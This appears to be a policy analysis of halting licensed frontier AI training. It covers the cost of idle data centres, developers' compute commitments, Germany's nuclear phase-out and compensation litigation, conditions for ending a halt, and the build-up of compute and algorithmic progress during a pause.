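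Sabotage has delayed nuclear programmes without ending them. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then greatly expanded a secret programme to enrich uranium. Historians disagree about whether Iraq would have come closer to a bomb if Israel had not bombed the reactor.

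If a few licensees trained in a few large buildings, a rival's threat to attack would be more believable because the rival would know what to target. The host government would also have more reason to put its data centres underground, spread them out or keep their locations secret, which would make it harder for inspectors to confirm that training had stopped.

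## The cost of stopping an approved programme, and of restarting it

A government that stops its own developers has to decide who pays for the halt, and licensing can raise the cost. Investors may take a licence as a sign that the state supports the training. They then put more money into it, and they have a better claim to compensation if the state later stops it. Officials also have more at stake, because stopping a programme they approved can look like admitting that they approved something dangerous.

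### What an idle data centre costs

Switching off an AI data centre saves little because building it costs so much. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) compares the broker Bernstein's estimate of about $35 billion for a one-gigawatt site with Nvidia's figure of $50–60 billion. Epoch AI estimates $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Foxconn, a manufacturer, puts sites that use Nvidia's newest chips at $47 billion per gigawatt (Wccftech, *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*).

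If a site costs $40 billion and its owner writes that off evenly over five years, the owner loses about $22 million a day ($40 billion ÷ (5 × 365)), whether or not the chips run. Leaving the chips off doesn't preserve much of their value, because chips lose value mainly when better ones appear.

Epoch AI's more detailed model, which includes financing and running costs, puts the cost at $8.5 billion a year, or $23 million a day. The daily cost would be about $36 million if the equipment lasted only three years, and about $19 million if it lasted seven. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, an idle site would save only about $1.6 million a day in electricity. The saving would be $3.6 million a day if the yearly power bill were $1.3 billion, as Foxconn estimates.

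A halt costs less if the chips can serve customers instead. A fully idle site loses $22 million a day. Assuming that the work for customers covers its share of the cost, the loss falls in proportion to the share of chips doing that work.

| Share of the site serving customers | Loss per day | Loss over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | $22 million | $2.0 billion |
| 20% | $17.5 million | $1.6 billion |
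| 70% | $6.6 million | $0.6 billion |
| All | None | None |

A developer that does a lot of research would start near the top of this table. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, cites the company's IPO prospectus, which shows that it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic could use its chips only to serve customers, about four fifths of its computing, measured by cost, would at first be idle, wasting about $54 million a day.

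To fill those chips, Anthropic would need roughly five times as much work from customers. The cost of serving customers had risen 135% in a year, and at that rate would take almost two years to grow fivefold. Anthropic could attract customers faster by cutting prices, but its prospectus lists lower prices as a risk to the business.

An international halt could cost much more if governments had not prepared for it. AI Futures Project thinks inspectors might be unable to confirm quickly that a rival's chips were only serving customers, so each country might have to shut down most of its chips temporarily. Ten gigawatts of idle capacity would cost about $220 million a day, or $20 billion over 90 days. Inspection equipment that let those chips keep working would pay for itself quickly.

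### Promises to cloud companies and shareholders

Developers have also promised to pay for computing they have not yet used. According to Kahn, Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to cloud companies, and as much as $750 billion if chip leases are included. It owes much of this money however little computing it uses, but most of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, its customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future business.

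$475 billion is almost fifteen years of revenue at the rate Anthropic earned it in early 2026, though this comparison exaggerates the burden because its revenue had grown fourteenfold in a year. Even with its research chips idle, its half-year revenue of $16.28 billion would have covered all its computing costs and left about $4 billion for salaries and everything else, so Anthropic could probably afford a halt of a few months. A halt of several years might bankrupt a developer that had ordered chips expecting new models to keep its sales growing.

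Some computing contracts can be ended at short notice. inter.capital, an investment site, reports that Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month and that either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. A licensing authority could require every licensee to have a similar clause, which in Anthropic's case would limit the loss on the contract to about $3.75 billion. The cloud company would then have to find another customer, perhaps when every other developer was also trying to end its contracts.

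The cloud companies have less cash to spare than they used to. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. If they borrow to make up the difference, a long halt would also hurt their lenders, so a government might worry about banks and pension funds as well as AI companies.

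Share offerings spread the financial risk of a halt to the public. SpaceX sold shares in June 2026, Anthropic filed for an offering in October, and investors expect OpenAI's next year, according to Parekh. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion shortly before it said in June that the world should have the option to slow down. OpenAI said in September that it was holding off on going public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News. A company that has not yet gone public can still choose to wait. Once it has millions of shareholders, a halt would reduce the savings of many voters.

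Shareholders would find it harder to argue that a halt had cheated them if the company had warned them that one was possible. Anthropic's prospectus already contains 94 pages on risks. A licensee could add to its own prospectus the exact grounds on which the authority might suspend its licence, and investors would pay less for the shares to account for that risk.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

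Germany has paid to stop a licensed industry, nuclear power, that involved only four companies. A 2002 law began a phase-out by limiting how much more electricity each reactor could produce. In late 2010 a new government raised those limits enough to keep reactors running for an average of 12 more years. In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan, and within days Chancellor Angela Merkel's government ordered the oldest German reactors shut down for three months. That summer parliament permanently closed eight of the country's 17 reactors and set closing dates for the rest, the last in 2022.

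In April 2011, RWE, one of the four companies, sued over the moratorium. The courts found the order unlawful because officials had not consulted the company before closing its Biblis plant, as World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful* reported. RWE claimed €235 million in damages, according to DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case*.

Two other companies had obeyed without suing. When E.ON later claimed €382 million and EnBW €261 million, courts dismissed both claims because the companies could have challenged the order immediately (Fischer, 2016, *Court rules against Eon's damage claim*). EnBW had worried about losing customers and damaging its image, but the court did not accept that as an excuse. It also held that the moratorium caused no losses after its three months ended (Energy Transition, 2016, *EnBW*).

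An AI authority could keep licensees from repeating RWE's successful argument by giving each one a hearing, even one of a few hours. It could also limit its liability by giving each halt order a fixed term. But a rule that companies must sue at once or lose their claims would fill the first days of an emergency pause with lawsuits.

None of the reactors covered by the moratorium ever restarted. AI licensees might therefore assume that a halt described as temporary could become permanent, and resist it from the start.

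The companies wanted far more for the permanent closures than for the moratorium, and by 2016 their claims totalled around €20 billion. That December Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, upheld most of the phase-out (*The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act*, 2016). It held that the state had not expropriated the reactors, because it had not acquired anything for itself or anyone else. The permission to run a reactor was not protected property, although the reactor and its permitted use were. The court also held that parliament could cancel the 12-year extension without paying for the lost electricity, because the companies had done nothing to earn the extension and had had little time to adapt to it.

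But the court found that the state owed companies something on two other counts. Some could not use up their allowances from 2002 before the new closing dates. Others had invested in their reactors because the state had just extended the reactors' lives. The Bundestag's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021), the contract that settled the dispute, limits the second count to investments made between 28 October 2010 and 16 March 2011.

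Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, but in 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that it did not meet the requirements of the 2016 judgment. The government and the companies reached a deal in March 2021. World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout* lists the payments, which were much smaller than the claims Fischer had reported.

| Company | Claim over the phase-out, as reported in 2016 | Payment agreed in 2021 |
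|---|---|---|
| E.ON | More than €8 billion | €42.5 million |
| RWE | About €6 billion, according to analysts | €880 million |
| Vattenfall | At least €4.7 billion | €1,425 million |
| EnBW | No constitutional claim | €80 million |

E.ON also got the free use of some electricity allowances, so it received more than its cash payment. Total compensation was €2.428 billion, and in return the companies dropped all their cases and promised not to bring new ones, according to the German government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*. The dropped cases included an international arbitration against Germany by Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns. The companies had already given up moratorium claims worth €600–800 million in 2016, as part of a deal that capped what they would pay for nuclear waste (Clean Energy Wire).

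Almost all of the money compensated the companies for losing something the state had promised them in law. The German environment ministry's summary, *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*, gives €2,285 million for electricity that the companies could no longer produce and only €142.5 million for wasted investments. An AI authority would take a similar risk if it licensed a developer to use a set amount of compute or to train until 2032. A licence with no guaranteed quantity or term would give the developer much less to claim compensation for.

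Having only four licensees probably helped to end the dispute, since one contract could cover them all. With twenty, a few might have held out for more compensation. Even so, the settlement came ten years after the moratorium, and the lawsuits did not keep the reactors running in the meantime. This suggests that compensation claims are more likely to discourage a hesitant government from ordering a halt than to prevent a determined one from doing so.

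### A right to suspend without paying

The usual reply to worries about compensation is that the authority can reserve the right to suspend a licence without paying. The developer would accept this condition when it took the licence, and its investors would know about it. The German judgment supports this reply, because the court protected what companies had done because they relied on the law, and nobody can reasonably rely on a permission that officials may withdraw at any time.

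American law is similar, with some exceptions. The Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property, but in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically count as a taking. Courts consider what the owners could reasonably have expected, among other things. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), regulators had promised favourable accounting rules to savings banks that took over failing ones, and Congress then changed the rules. The Court held that the government had broken a contract and owed damages. A licence should therefore not be worded like a promise to let the company train in return for its investment.

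Investors would charge something for the extra risk. Suppose they expect a 10% chance each year of a six-month halt. The chips would then be idle 5% of the time on average, which for a site that costs $8.5 billion a year comes to $425 million a year, or less if the chips can serve customers during a halt. Licensees could probably bear this, but the authority would have to be willing to enforce the clause as written. If investors expected the government to rescue a suspended developer, they would ignore the clause, and the government would face costs it thought the clause had avoided.

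The clause doesn't help when officials are reluctant to admit a mistake. An AI authority might defend a training run it had approved, as the FAA defended the 737 MAX. Congress partly dealt with this problem in aviation in 1974 by making the accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, fully independent of the transport department. Similarly, a separate body could decide on AI halts and leave the licensing authority only to grant licences.

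Officials may be able to stop an approved programme without saying that anyone was wrong to approve it. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted that Fukushima had revealed no new danger in German reactors, but held that parliament could still respond to a change in the public's view of an old danger, at least for a technology with such high risks. An AI authority could order a halt on similar grounds after an accident at an unlicensed company, without claiming that its own licensees had become less safe.

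### When a halt should end

Governments have seldom agreed in advance on what would make a restriction unnecessary. Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* examines eight agreements or pairs of agreements: four treaties on nuclear weapons and missile defence, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris climate agreement, and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer with its Montreal Protocol. None specifies how to tell that the treaty has achieved its purpose and can end. Their exit terms mainly cover states that want to leave early, often after three to twelve months' notice.

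Finke then rates seven conditions for relaxing a limit on AI training. A condition is accurate if it is met only when the danger has fallen, and verifiable if everyone can tell whether it has been met. It preserves sovereignty if it leaves states a realistic way out. The last column shows how well similar conditions have worked in other treaties.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
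|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so all parties must consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
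| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Of the conditions for ending a halt, only progress in safety and preparedness scores high on accuracy, but nobody knows how to specify it. Finke describes a test in which people are paid to make a model produce harmful output. In one such trial, no tester broke the model's defences on all ten tasks in a total of 3,000 hours. When the developer opened a challenge to the public, several people did it within five days, so a halt that ended after the first result would have ended too early.

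A fixed date is much easier to check, but Finke warns that developers could spend the last months of the halt preparing for that date. Navies did the same in the 1930s, when the Washington treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty at the end of 1936, and while the limit was still in force, Japanese designers were working on the *Yamato*, a ship nearly twice that size. Builders laid its keel in November 1937.

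Finke recommends that the limit last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the states could not agree on them by the end of the five years, they could extend the limit by two years or let it lapse. A state could also withdraw with four months' notice after extraordinary events.

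If the states agree on nothing, however, the limit ends, so a government that wants to resume training would only need to reject every proposed condition and wait. If the limit continued by default, a government that wanted it to last forever could also get its way by rejecting every proposal. A compromise would be to let the limit rise slowly unless the states agreed otherwise, so that neither side got everything it wanted by refusing to negotiate.

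The four-month notice period is based on how quickly a data centre can be built. Finke imagines a state outside the agreement that has obtained enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. But a member that withdrew would already have idle data centres, so it could load a saved checkpoint and start training the day its notice ended. The remaining members would also have only four months to persuade it to stay. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

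### Chips and ideas that pile up

Training can restart from a higher level than it stopped at, because companies may keep building data centres and researchers may keep finding better methods while it is halted. AI Futures Project calls the unused chips "dry tinder" that could make AI advance extremely fast if an agreement broke down.

The effect grows quickly with the length of the halt. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Suppose that this growth continues during a halt, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, the low end of estimates. The first large run after the halt could then exceed the last one before it by the following factors.

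| Length of the halt | Construction and research continue | Construction stops, research continues | Construction stops, research at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 10 | 3 | 1.7 |
| Two years | 97 | 9 | 3 |
| Five years | About 92,000 | 243 | 16 |

The largest figure in the table is too high to use as a forecast, because companies would order fewer chips if they could not train with them, and power supplies would limit how many they could run. But the table does show that stopping construction matters more the longer the halt lasts. After a two-year halt with no other restrictions, developers could make a 97-fold jump in a single run, whereas without a halt they would have made the same gains in many steps and could have studied a new model after each one.

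AI Futures Project expects less to accumulate during a purely American halt, which could last only about a year.

An authority can spread the jump out by raising the compute limit in stages, as Finke envisages. Suppose the largest data centre has grown elevenfold during a two-year halt and keeps growing at the same rate. If the authority triples the limit every six months, starting six months after the halt, the limit will catch up with the hardware after five steps, or two and a half years. If it only doubles the limit each time, catching up will take about twelve years. Better algorithms would increase the gain in capability at each step, so the authority would need to test the resulting models as well as count chips.

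### Restarting three developers or twenty

A staged restart is easier with few licensees, because someone has to check that each developer is ready. Suppose each check takes a team of evaluators two months, and the authority has three teams. They could clear three licensees in two months, but twenty would take 14 months.

If each developer could resume as soon as it passed, the first of the twenty would get a year's head start on the last, and all of them would press the evaluators to hurry. If everyone waited for the last, the other 19 companies would pay for idle chips until the slowest one passed. With three licensees, waiting for all three is much cheaper, and the authority can start them on the same day.

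Having few licensees can be a disadvantage if the halt collapses before any staged restart. If three equal companies held the licensed chips instead of twenty, each would have a third of them rather than a twentieth, and could make a first run almost seven times as large. The authority could reduce this danger by limiting how many new chips a licensee may install during a halt, which would also reduce the cost of idle equipment. Licensees might object that outsiders would keep installing chips, and the authority could not answer this objection well if it were unable to find hidden chips.

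### A halt compared with a standing ban

A standing ban on frontier training makes it much harder to restart quickly, because researchers find other jobs, companies stop ordering training clusters, and investors put their money elsewhere. Licensees in a halt keep their teams, chips and checkpoints together, so they can resume training within days. Society therefore loses little if the halt was a false alarm. But if the danger is real and hard to prove, a weak minister or a single election result could be enough to restart training.

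The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. All three stayed ready to resume, though not equally. Secret preparations helped the Soviet Union break the pause on 1 September 1961, and it carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest human-made explosion ever. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks, but did not begin a new series in the atmosphere until April 1962. When the three countries banned tests in the atmosphere in 1963, American military leaders insisted on staying ready to resume them, and this readiness made the ban easier for the United States to accept.

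If a government banned frontier training today, companies and investors would immediately lose much of what they have spent on chips for it, but nobody would have a reason to buy more. Under licensing, developers keep building, so a halt becomes more expensive with every year of delay. If licensees' training capacity doubled every year from 10 gigawatts, the daily cost of leaving it idle would rise from $220 million to almost $1.8 billion in three years. However, licensing allows developers to produce useful models in the meantime, and the revenue from them may grow as fast as the cost of a halt.

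Some opponents of licensing reject any scheme that lets a chosen project exceed a limit set for everyone else. They argue that the limit exists because nobody, including a supervised international laboratory, knows how to build very powerful AI safely. In their view, the laboratory should not train above the limit unless doing so is safe enough, in which case governments will want to do it too. These opponents also expect the public to accept a rule without exceptions more readily than one that reserves a dangerous technology for a favoured group.

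Any particular training run by an exempt project could still be unsafe, though defenders can reasonably argue that there would be fewer accidents, because supervisors would watch the project more closely and one careful project would take fewer risks than several racing companies. Finke similarly argues that a global AI project would still need rules for when to stop its own work and when to resume.

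The objection doesn't apply during a halt that covers every licensee, provided that the authority doesn't exempt a national laboratory or a military programme. It still applies to whatever the licensees train before the halt. By keeping a few developers at the frontier, the authority risks one of them building a dangerous model before anyone orders a halt.
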